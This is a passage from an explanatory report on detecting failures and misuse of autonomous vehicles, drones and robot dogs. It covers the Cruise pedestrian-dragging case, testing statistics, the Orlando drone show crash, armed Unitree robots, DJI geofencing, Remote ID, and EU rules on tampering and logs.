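| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software orders braking and a turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
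| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a driving problem and orders a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) farther on | 0 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute by then. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way.

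The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had commanded braking by then. It did so about half a second later. Exponent still concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the car needed to command braking. Cruise went further in a public summary of the findings, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her".

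Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is more convincing. People typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman criticizes how the car drove in the seconds before that. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise, and California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

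### Why the car moved again

The collision detector registered the impact. To select a response, it also had to determine which side of the car had been hit, which it did from the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, and the sensors detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The detector therefore recorded a side impact.

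The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop. The car would have stayed where it was if the software had classified the impact correctly, and probably also if the map had been correct.

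Better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough, because the software needed to locate the woman. After a collision, it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not matter.

Other evidence on board pointed to a person under the car:

| Evidence | Time | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| The left front wheel ran over something | 0.23 s | The anti-lock brakes activated |
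| A side camera showed her feet and lower legs | From impact to final stop | It briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them |
| The left front wheel spun because her body held the car back | 3.8 s | Traction control activated |
| The left rear wheel turned out of step with the others | By 5.8 s | It ordered the car to stop |

Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning the parts worked as designed but the design could not handle the situation. Attestation would have shown that the car was running the approved software, and a check on the planner would have found that the manoeuvre was permitted.

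The industry calls the safe state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means less than it seems to, since the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over is often sensible for a car that breaks down in traffic, but only if moving a few metres is harmless, and here the movement itself caused the injury. San Francisco had also criticised Cruise heavily for cars that stopped and blocked streets, which Koopman suggests may have encouraged designers to keep them moving.

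If the diversion began when the car started to pull over, the time to harm was almost zero, and no monitor that waited for the car to move could have met the timing condition. The software had to interpret the collision correctly during a stop of 0.05 seconds, or keep the car still until a person or another system had checked.

### The check that limited the injury

One monitor did work, by comparing the rotation of the four wheels, which should agree closely when a car rolls forward normally. The woman's body disturbed the left rear wheel, and the difference built up until the software put the car into a degraded state, a mode for driving with a malfunction. Like the residual tests on drones, this check detects odd motion whatever its cause, so a damaged wheel might have triggered it too.

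The wheel check took four seconds from the start of the pull-over, and the car took three more to stop. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that Cruise's documents define this mode as gradually slowing down. A harder stop would have shortened the dragging. Without the check, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), so the check may have shortened the dragging by as much as 80 feet.

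### Whether remote staff could have stopped it

Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona 700 to 800 miles away, did not supervise each car continuously. The car connected to them within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from a later internal interview, one assistant saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant to confirm this.

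If an assistant had seen the picture at five seconds and taken one to two seconds to react, in line with Streeter's figures, a stop command would have gone out after six or seven seconds, when the car was already slowing down. The video also reached Arizona with a slight delay. The staff could therefore have spared the woman very little harm, if any. Cruise told regulators that the staff's input came only after the final stop.

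Remote staff would have had plenty of time to look at the scene if the car had waited. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until they have done so. A 30-second wait would block a lane, but collisions are rare enough to make that acceptable. This safeguard would still depend on the staff's judgement, and according to Cruise's internal notes, the remote team classed this accident as a "minor collision". A safety driver in the car would have been a stronger safeguard, and Koopman thinks Cruise had removed those drivers too early.

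In a separate failure, the staff were slow to call for help. A bystander's call alerted the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted them.

### Three weeks with the same software on the road

Every car in the driverless fleet had the same collision detector, so another pedestrian could have suffered the same injury. Cruise had much more time to prevent a second injury than the first. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took photographs. The full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise's system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after all the car's other data had uploaded. By then, an engineer had worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but only at 3:45, more than six hours after the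 crash.

Later that day, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere. This was more than three weeks after the accident, although Cruise had detected what happened within hours.

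Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report*, submitted on 2 November 2023, covers 950 installations of its driverless software. According to the report, the defect is that the collision detector may make the car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in front of it. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

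In response, Cruise updated the collision detector's software. It says that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. That is evidence that the update handles the known case, but weaker evidence that it would handle a cyclist trapped under the rear of a car or a child whom the lidar misses altogether.

### What failure-free testing can establish

Suppose each test has the same unknown probability p of failure, and the tests are independent. The probability that n tests in a row succeed is

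(1 − p)ⁿ

To find an upper limit for p with 95% confidence, set this expression equal to 0.05. If p were any higher, a clean run of n tests would happen less than 5% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution for small p is

p ≈ 3/n

A car that passes 300 tests without failing therefore has a failure rate below about 1%, and one that passes 3,000 has a rate below about 0.1%. The same rule works for miles.

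Cruise's five million miles without a pedestrian injury could show only that such injuries happened less than once every 1.7 million miles. The defect caused dangerous collisions much less often than that. If it caused one every 10 million miles on average, a fleet would have a 61% chance of driving five million miles without one. If it caused one every 100 million miles, the chance would be 95%. A fleet with this defect would therefore be expected to have a clean record over that distance.

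Fatal accidents are rarer still. RAND, an American research organisation, took the human rate from 2013, when 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. This comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule then gives

n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

That is also RAND's figure, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A fleet of 3,000 could cover it in five months. Either test would show only that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, and a single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

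Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. It argues that such models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for use with zero to ten fatal crashes. Measuring injuries instead of deaths also gives results sooner. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate with about 3.9 million injury-free miles. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because fatal and non-fatal crashes may have different causes.

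Driverless Future points out that all these calculations assume that failures are independent and that their rate stays constant. Neither assumption holds for long on real roads. A fleet could drive 275 million miles on dry motorways in daylight without meeting one person on a crossing at night, and its record would be almost no help in predicting how safely it would drive in San Francisco. Those miles also wouldn't test how the fleet handles a deliberate attack.

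The rate can also change with each software update. Strictly speaking, the count of miles restarts at zero, because a new collision detector may make mistakes that the old one did not. In practice, engineers can reuse some of the evidence if they can show that the update did not change the relevant parts. Cruise had changed the detector itself, so its earlier miles provided no statistical support for the new one.

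Testing a dangerous situation directly is far more efficient than waiting for it to occur in ordinary driving. A company could place a dummy in front of a car 3,000 times, in different positions, and check that the car stays still after the impact. But somebody has to think of the situation first. According to Koopman, even after the accident, Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

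### A drone show over the wrong spot

The drone accident at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 also involved no attacker, but there was time to find the mistake before the drones took off. The company Sky Elements had laid out 500 small drones for a Christmas light show. Shortly after take-off, drones collided and fell, and one flew into the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

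The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that someone had entered the wrong centre point in the show software, according to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026). This moved the flight area 59 feet (18 metres) and brought it closer to the spectators. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the pilot had also failed to update the geofence, a virtual boundary that drones must not cross.

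The drones' status checks did not reveal this. About five drones had rejected the launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet minutes before the show. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, all systems then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. But the file with the final flight paths had never reached the fleet. The green lights showed that the drones were ready to fly but did not confirm that they had the right paths in the right place. Comparing the settings with the approved plan would have exposed the errors before takeoff.

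The drone had been flying for less than a minute when it hit the boy. It climbed to about 138 feet, hovered, and reached up to 66 mph before it crossed the geofence. At that speed, a drone covers the missing 59 feet in 0.6 seconds.

The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the rest finish the show, telling investigators that intervening could have created more hazards. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, pausing the show and recovering the drones would have taken several steps, with hundreds of aircraft on planned paths around one another. He may have been right, since a sudden stop could have caused more collisions. As in San Francisco, the safe response depended on where everything was at that moment.

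The pilot later said that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the accident. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, locked flight settings and independent verification of the show's parameters. Independent verification is probably the most useful, because someone who has typed in the wrong centre point can easily check the drones against the same wrong point.

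### Crash reports to the American regulator

A 2021 standing order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, so that the agency can notice problems across whole fleets. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise filed reports due within one, ten and 30 days.

The first two reports left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that a paralegal had drafted and filed them with little oversight, although Koopman notes that a deputy general counsel and a communications director had both approved a draft narrative that omitted the dragging. NHTSA, however, received the full video within hours of a meeting on 3 October. Cruise's policy at such meetings was to let the video "speak for itself", and its staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Connection problems also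 disrupted the video at several of these meetings. A regulator that relied on the written reports would have known about the collision with a pedestrian but not about the defect that made it worse.

Reports can still reveal a pattern that no single crash shows. NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after receiving two crash reports under the order. It also identified two public reports, from outside the mandatory system, of cars encroaching on people at crossings. A requirement to report crashes can leave out the near misses that precede them.

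A manufacturer has much better evidence than its regulator because it holds the data from every trip. The defect in Cruise's detector could have shown up in a harmless bump, if the software recorded a side impact and the camera showed a frontal one. A person could have compared the two in a few minutes after each contact. Cruise reviewed its historical driving data for such cases only after the accident, and the review took about three weeks.

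## Owners who arm civilian drones and walking robots

In October 2022, six companies, including Unitree and Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, promised not to arm the general-purpose robots they sell. In *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, they explained that "a small number of people" had recently publicised home-made attempts to arm robots on general sale.

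Two of the companies' promises concern detection. They said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk, but they named no feature and set no date. They also wrote that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, so it is unclear how they would treat an army that arms a civilian robot.

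An owner who arms a robot already has the password and does not need to change its software, so attestation and a motion monitor could both fail to detect a problem.

### Armed robot dogs before and after the pledge

Armed robots made by Unitree appeared both before and after the company signed. The best accounts come from Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and supply chains, and from the Reuters reporter Martina, who wrote about Unitree in August 2026. Some identifications are much firmer than others:

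| Date | Where the robot appeared | Robot | Evidence of its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Online video of a robot firing a gun | Unitree model | Identical appearance |
| August 2022 | Arms fair in Moscow | Probably a Unitree Go1 | Similar shape under a black suit |
| Autumn 2023 | US Marine Corps exercise with a rocket launcher | Unitree Go1 | Martina's report |
| May 2024 | Chinese-Cambodian military exercise | Unitree B1 | Company name on the robot |
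| April 2025 | Chinese army video | Unitree Go2 | Logo in a close-up |
| July 2025 | Military training at a college in Chongqing | Two Unitree robots | Kharon's identification |
| October 2025 | Chinese practice beach landings | "Robot Wolf" | Another Chinese company makes it |

In the first case, Air Force Times (2022) reported that a private individual, the Russian hoverbike manufacturer Alexander Atamanov, had fitted out the robot in the July video. After the Moscow fair, Unitree's co-founder Chen Li said that the company did not sell to Russia's military and could not track where a Go1 had come from. "It must be someone reselling the product to them," Chen said in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker distances itself from Russian military convention* (2022).

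At the start of the exercise in Cambodia, the handlers showed only that the robots could walk (Taipei Times, 2024). Chinese state television later broadcast one firing a rifle. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* describes it as looking like a consumer product with a conventional rifle bolted on top. Unitree told reporters it had no contract or business relationship with any military-related party, and the NZ Herald wrote that nobody knew how the army had obtained the robot.

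It is less clear which robot fired in the April 2025 video. Kharon describes an armed robot firing at a target, followed by a close-up of the Go2 logo. Martina writes that Go2 robots appeared alongside Chinese troops, but that a modified B1 fired the mounted rifle.

A maker that relied on public video to find misused robots would also get false alarms. DW examined a clip that supposedly showed Chinese soldiers' humanoid robots at target practice. The robots resembled Unitree's G1, but the scenes were AI-generated. One post presenting the clip as a Unitree shooting test had more than 1.5 million views. Real footage can also mislead, because not every armed Chinese robot dog is Unitree's. AFP's *Dogs of war* (2025) covers a state television report on armed "wolf" robots, and the Robot Wolf that Martina mentions comes from a different company.

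Whether these robots were diverted depends on whether the operator or the manufacturer defines their purpose. The Chinese army and the US Marines were using them as they wished, so a monitor that compared each robot's behavior with its operator's orders would find no mismatch. But this use went against the civilian purpose that Unitree had declared, which the company had little means of enforcing.

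### What a maker can learn about its customers

Boston Dynamics says it works with prospective customers to understand how they plan to use its robots, and stays in contact after the sale (RoboticsTomorrow, *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter*, 2022). This is easier for a company whose robot costs $75,000 than for Unitree, whose Go2 starts at $1,600. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, or about 70 every working day.

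Even so, nine full-time reviewers could spend an hour on each of those sales. The bigger problem is that a buyer can lie, or tell the truth and later resell the robot. Unitree has also sold similar robots through Amazon, where it may learn little more about the buyer than a name and an address.

Sales checks would still have caught some warning signs. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers in China held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". A reviewer who read this should have questioned the sale, since Unitree had signed the pledge two months earlier. The records do not show that any of these universities supplied the robots in the army's exercises. But state media reported that students and staff at the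 Chongqing college had developed its armed demonstration with a military training team, so a sale to a college does not guarantee civilian use.

A maker may still receive data from a robot after selling it, such as the joint torques that the G1 reports to its maker's servers. A heavy object on a robot's back would increase the torque in its legs, and software could check every robot in a fleet for a lasting increase. However, the extra weight could equally be a camera or a battery. An owner who blocks the reports for security or privacy also hides any misuse from the maker.

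Some makers could also build in remote disabling, a command sent over the internet that stops a robot from working. Suppose Unitree could disable B1s this way and recognised an armed one on television. The company name on its side would identify the model but not the individual robot. Without a serial number, Unitree could either do nothing or disable every B1, including those doing harmless work. The armed robot would also have to be online to receive the command.

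The law may also stop a maker from reporting what it knows. In March 2025, China introduced rules that restrict what people can publish about its military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the army's use of its robots, disclosing that would break the law.

### What the robot could notice

A robot could check its own load without sending data to anyone. But an owner who regularly attaches different equipment would have good reason to turn off the warning.

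A gun's recoil would be more distinctive. A 4-gram bullet leaving at 900 metres a second pushes a 50-kilogram robot backwards at about 7 centimetres a second, which its motion sensors could register. By then the bullet has left the barrel, so an alarm could at best prevent further shots.

A maker could also design a robot to work only with approved accessories, identified by a digital signature. That would make some modifications harder, but also exclude the home-made sensors that university laboratories attach to their robots. An owner with full access to the software could remove the restriction, and would probably need to be able to for many kinds of research.

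Most robots send their alarms to the owner, who in these cases already knows about the weapon, so even a perfect sensor would not be enough. To be useful, an alarm would have to stop the robot automatically or go to someone else without the owner being able to block it.

### DJI replaces no-fly zones with warnings

Software can recognise a forbidden place much more easily than it can recognise a weapon. In 2013, the Chinese drone maker DJI introduced geofences, based on satellite positioning, around restricted areas such as airports, government buildings and prisons. A pilot who wanted to fly in a no-fly zone had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to grant an unlocking licence.

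This system helped with early detection because the drone could enforce the restriction without waiting for police, and DJI learned before the flight who wanted to enter a zone. However, DJI had to trust what applicants said about their plans.

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", which alert pilots but let them decide whether to fly. The change applied to most of its consumer and professional drones once owners updated their maps. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024 (DJI, 2025).

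In a second statement, DJI gave several reasons:

- Aviation authorities hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years regulators had not made geofencing compulsory.
- DJI's old map followed an international standard for airports that did not always match the official American map.
- Pilots with instant permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to wait for DJI, and the delays also affected emergency services.

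DJI denied that politics had influenced the decision and wrote that geofencing had always been a tool for education, not enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the unlocking licence, because requiring a pilot to get DJI's permission to take off is a form of enforcement.

Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) raises the concern that drones under 250 grams lost their geofence even though they do not always broadcast their identity. A DJI drone of this size had recently hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and damaged its wing, and the FBI said it would have to use "investigative means" to find the pilot. The article also quotes critics of the change, including Brendan Schulman, who once led DJI's policy work.

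The collision shows how hard it can be to trace a small drone, but it is not evidence against DJI's decision, because it happened a few days before the change. DJI's claim that there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe only weakly supports the decision, because the change had been in force there for a year at most, and serious collisions are rare enough that a year without one would not be surprising.

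Geofencing was better suited to stopping careless pilots than hostile ones. DJI says it introduced geofencing to prevent people from entering restricted airspace unintentionally. It would not have stopped an armed drone over an ordinary park, which is not restricted airspace, and a drone's owner has the time and physical access to alter it. Still, most people who fly drones near an airport probably mean no harm, and if geofencing keeps them away, the remaining flights deserve more attention.

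### How Remote ID works

DJI argues that authorities now have better ways to identify drones than they did in 2013. The main one in the United States is Remote ID, which the FAA compares to a digital licence plate. Most drones must continuously broadcast an identifying number, the time, and their position, height and speed. Drones with built-in Remote ID also broadcast the operator's position. Owners of older drones can add a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead.

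The signals use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a phone can receive them, but only near the drone. The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet, but dropped this from the final rule because of practical difficulties. The owner's name is kept in an FAA database that the public cannot search, and is not part of the broadcast.

Remote ID therefore lets an officer with a receiver see where the operator is standing and go there without knowing the operator's name. The officer can also ask the FAA who registered the drone, which helps trace someone who has already left.

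*Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that police were barely using Remote ID, the signal a drone broadcasts to identify itself. The state, local and tribal agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID, and one thought it would help but did not know how to use it. To get an owner's details, police had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also dealt with matters such as drug smuggling by air. The agents typically replied within 48 hours.

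All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed this with GAO said that relying on an agent would significantly delay a response. Seven agencies are too few to represent American police, but a two-day wait is clearly too long to stop a flight. A drone one kilometre from a stadium, flying at 15 metres a second, arrives in 67 seconds. Even an officer who received its signal immediately would have little chance of reaching the operator in time. The officer would have a much better chance if the drone hovered over the crowd for 15 minutes.

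Access to names has since improved. GAO's follow-up reports that by January 2026 the FAA had built DiSCVR, an interface that lets authorised users retrieve registrations and flight permissions. At a conference in March 2026, the FAA showed police an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. But the Department of Justice had chosen not to take part and had no direct access, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not confirmed that it had finished its own police application, which it had expected to complete by the end of August 2025.

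A broadcast also doesn't include what a drone is carrying, so a registered owner can put a dangerous load on a drone that transmits every required detail correctly. Someone willing to arm a drone illegally may be just as willing to break the broadcasting rule. A missing signal is only a weak clue, because recreational drones of up to 250 grams generally do not have to register, and any drone may fly without Remote ID in certain FAA-approved areas. Justice officials nevertheless told GAO that the system might help the FBI separate registered drones from unregistered ones that could have a criminal purpose.

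Radar and radio receivers can provide a check that does not depend on the owner's honesty. If radar detects a drone but no identification arrives, police have a reason to look more closely. But small drones are hard to detect at low altitude, as the Baltic states found with stray military drones. Airport plans that GAO reviewed in 2024 also expected local police to respond first, although the law allowed only some federal agencies to use drone detection and counter-drone technology, and only in certain situations.

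Remote ID applies only to aircraft, so a robot dog does not have to broadcast its owner's number. A bystander who sees a weapon on one has to describe the robot to the police, who may arrive after it has left.

### The New Jersey sightings

In late 2024, thousands of Americans reported mysterious drones at night, at first mainly in New Jersey. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips within a few weeks, which produced about 100 leads, according to a joint federal statement published by the airport executives' association AAAE (2024). Investigators thought these 100 reports were credible enough to pursue (WHYY, *Mystery drone sightings continue in New Jersey and across the U.S*).

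That is one lead for every 50 tips, and a lead is not a confirmed case of misuse. On 12 December, DHS (2024) and the FBI said they had no evidence of a threat to national security or public safety. A few days later, after examining technical data and the tips, federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars (WOKV).

At ten minutes per tip, one person would need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to read and sort 5,000 tips. A report of a real attack could easily have waited in that queue. Harmless events vastly outnumbered dangerous ones, as they do in a large robot fleet. More than a million drones were registered in the United States, and thousands flew on any given day.

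Remote ID receivers could have identified many of the lawful drones within seconds, but would not have helped with sightings of stars. Witnesses were also judging distant lights in the dark, which is unusually difficult. Somebody standing five metres from a robot dog in daylight can see a rifle on its back, so reports of armed walking robots might be more reliable, though they would often come very late.

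### Should makers keep control after the sale?

Supporters of manufacturer controls point out that a manufacturer may be the only outsider to learn anything before a robot is misused. A sales form or an application to unlock a no-fly zone can arrive days before a flight, whereas Remote ID starts at take-off and a bystander usually sees the robot even later. The signatories of the 2022 pledge accepted some responsibility for preventing misuse when they promised to review their customers.

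One objection is surveillance, since a maker would have to collect data from every owner, including those who use robots at home, to spot the rare one who arms a robot. American politicians have raised this concern about Unitree. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited the rifle-carrying robot in Cambodia in a letter about the company, and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, has called Unitree's machines "potential surveillance devices".

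Makers can also obstruct lawful uses. DJI's manual approvals delayed rescue services that already had permission to fly. A maker that disabled every robot with unfamiliar equipment would interrupt research, and owners who modify their robots to fix security flaws could lose the use of them.

The best-supported objection is that attackers could take over the maker's channel. Anyone with the right key could gain full control of Unitree's older Go1 robot through a remote connection service called CloudSail. American officials cited that flaw and the later Bluetooth takeovers when they restricted foreign robots in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). They raised the same concern about power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. Researchers had found 46 flaws in inverters from three manufacturers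 and described how an attacker might control many at once, although nobody had observed such an attack.

A remote stop command for a whole fleet would be an obvious target for hackers. It would also do little to detect armed robots, because the maker must already know which robot to stop. There is a much better case for reviewing sales, since a review gives nobody a connection to the robot, and the North University documents suggest that it could have raised questions about at least one buyer. No-fly zones stored on the drone are also a reasonable compromise, because the drone can enforce them without a remote command or a constant stream of data to the maker.

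### Laws and proposals in 2025 and 2026

Recent US federal measures have mostly concerned foreign makers, not owners. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing restricts future government contracts but does not impose sanctions, according to Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China's*.

On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from receiving the approval they need for import or sale. The rule covers connected ground robots heavier than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and excludes drones and road vehicles. It also applies to robot vacuums and lawnmowers, according to The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Owners can keep their robots, shops can still sell models approved earlier,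 and makers can release security updates until at least January 2029.

The FCC's rule may reduce the number of robots that a foreign company could control remotely. It does not stop an American owner from arming a Go2 bought in 2024 or a robot made in the United States.

Other proposals deal directly with armed robots, including police robots. In 2016, police in Dallas attached a bomb to a robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. The robot's authorised operators had repurposed it, so no check on logins or software would have raised an alarm. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* describes a bill by Jennifer Gutierrez, a New York City councillor, that would make the police department's existing ban on arming robots permanent but would not apply to drones. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police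 Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls for legislation that covers both robots and drones.

Massachusetts legislators considered a broader bill in 2026, the Responsible Robotics Act. According to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, it would ban making, selling or using armed robots, and using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Offenders would face criminal penalties, and victims could sue. The bill exempts federal defence work and the state's National Guard, lets the attorney general grant waivers for research, and allows police to use robots for tasks such as bomb disposal. Police would have to publish regular reports on their use of robots and get a warrant where constitutional protections apply.

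A ban on fitting weapons to robots could let police act earlier. Without one, police who learn that somebody has mounted a gun on a robot dog may have to wait for a threat or a shot, depending on local weapons law. If fitting the gun is itself an offence, they can act as soon as they learn of it from a neighbour, a shopkeeper or an online video, possibly weeks before the owner uses the robot against anyone.

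## European rules on tampering, logs and incident reports

While the Massachusetts bill targets people who arm or misuse robots, the European Union has placed most of the duties on manufacturers through two laws on tampering. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires robots to resist tampering and collect evidence of it. The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report attacks on their products within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. Under these laws, a robot could hold good evidence of a diversion hours before it hurts anyone, but nobody is required to check that evidence in time.

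### Which machines the Machinery Regulation covers

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023) replaces a directive from 2006 and covers machinery in general, including factory arms and warehouse robots. Road vehicles and aircraft have their own rules, so robotaxis and most drones fall outside it. It also excludes weapons, machines specially designed for the military or police, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and many household appliances.

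A robot that reached the EU market before 20 January 2027 only has to meet the old directive. A warehouse that bought its fleet in 2026 could therefore run robots without the new logs for many years.

The EU had amended or corrected the Machinery Regulation three times by July 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A correction moved the start date from 14 to 20 January 2027, a 2024 law added procedures for emergencies, and a 2026 law changed the treatment of AI. Neither law postponed the requirements on tampering. In October 2026, Cyprus's labour inspectors still expected the regulation to apply from January 2027, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026).

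The 2026 change concerns AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a camera system that detects people. The EU's AI Act would have applied technical requirements to such systems. To avoid an overlap, the EU decided to put those requirements into the Machinery Regulation, but the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to do so, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's articles on logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, all of which could help detect a diversion.

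### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III deals with "corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate alteration. It has four main requirements:

- Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the robot needs to meet the safety rules, and protect them adequately. Hardware that gives access to this software needs protection too.
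- The robot must be able to show at any time which safety-related software it has installed.
- The robot must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, and of any change to the software or its configuration. The same applies to interventions in the hardware that gives access to critical software.

The evidence must cover both legitimate and illegitimate interventions. This is sensible because the robot cannot distinguish an intruder with a stolen password from an engineer. If it records every intervention, a supervisor can check whether any engineer was working at the time.

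The list of installed software is a weaker form of attestation because the regulation does not require cryptographic proof. If an intruder changes only a setting, the version number is still correct, and the only evidence is the record of the change.

### Control systems and their logs

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the operator nor the robot, while learning, may then change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous.

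The section also sets minimum periods for two kinds of log:

| Record | Machines concerned | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of interventions (1.1.9) | Those with software or data critical to safety | None stated |
| Tracing log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after the sale (1.2.1) | Machines in general | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems (1.2.1) | Those with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

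The five-year rule is hard to interpret for a change of settings, because the period starts when software is uploaded, and changing settings may not involve an upload. It is also unclear whether the one-year rule covers a neural network that stopped learning before the manufacturer sold the robot, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving".

Both logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine conforms to Annex III. Their purpose is narrower than that of the ethical black box, which Winfield and Jirotka designed to explain accidents. A warehouse operator can choose to keep a separate security log and monitor it continuously.

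Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* illustrates why access to such records matters. It imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, and only the driver's braking prevents an accident. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The article argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's requirements for AI. This slightly overstates the gap, because the one-year log might contain the decision not to brake. But the regulation gives only the authority a right to request the log, so the driver might never see it.

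### Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software that can connect to a network or another device, which includes most modern robots. Manufacturers outside the EU must comply if they sell there (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty already covers products on the market, including those their makers no longer support.

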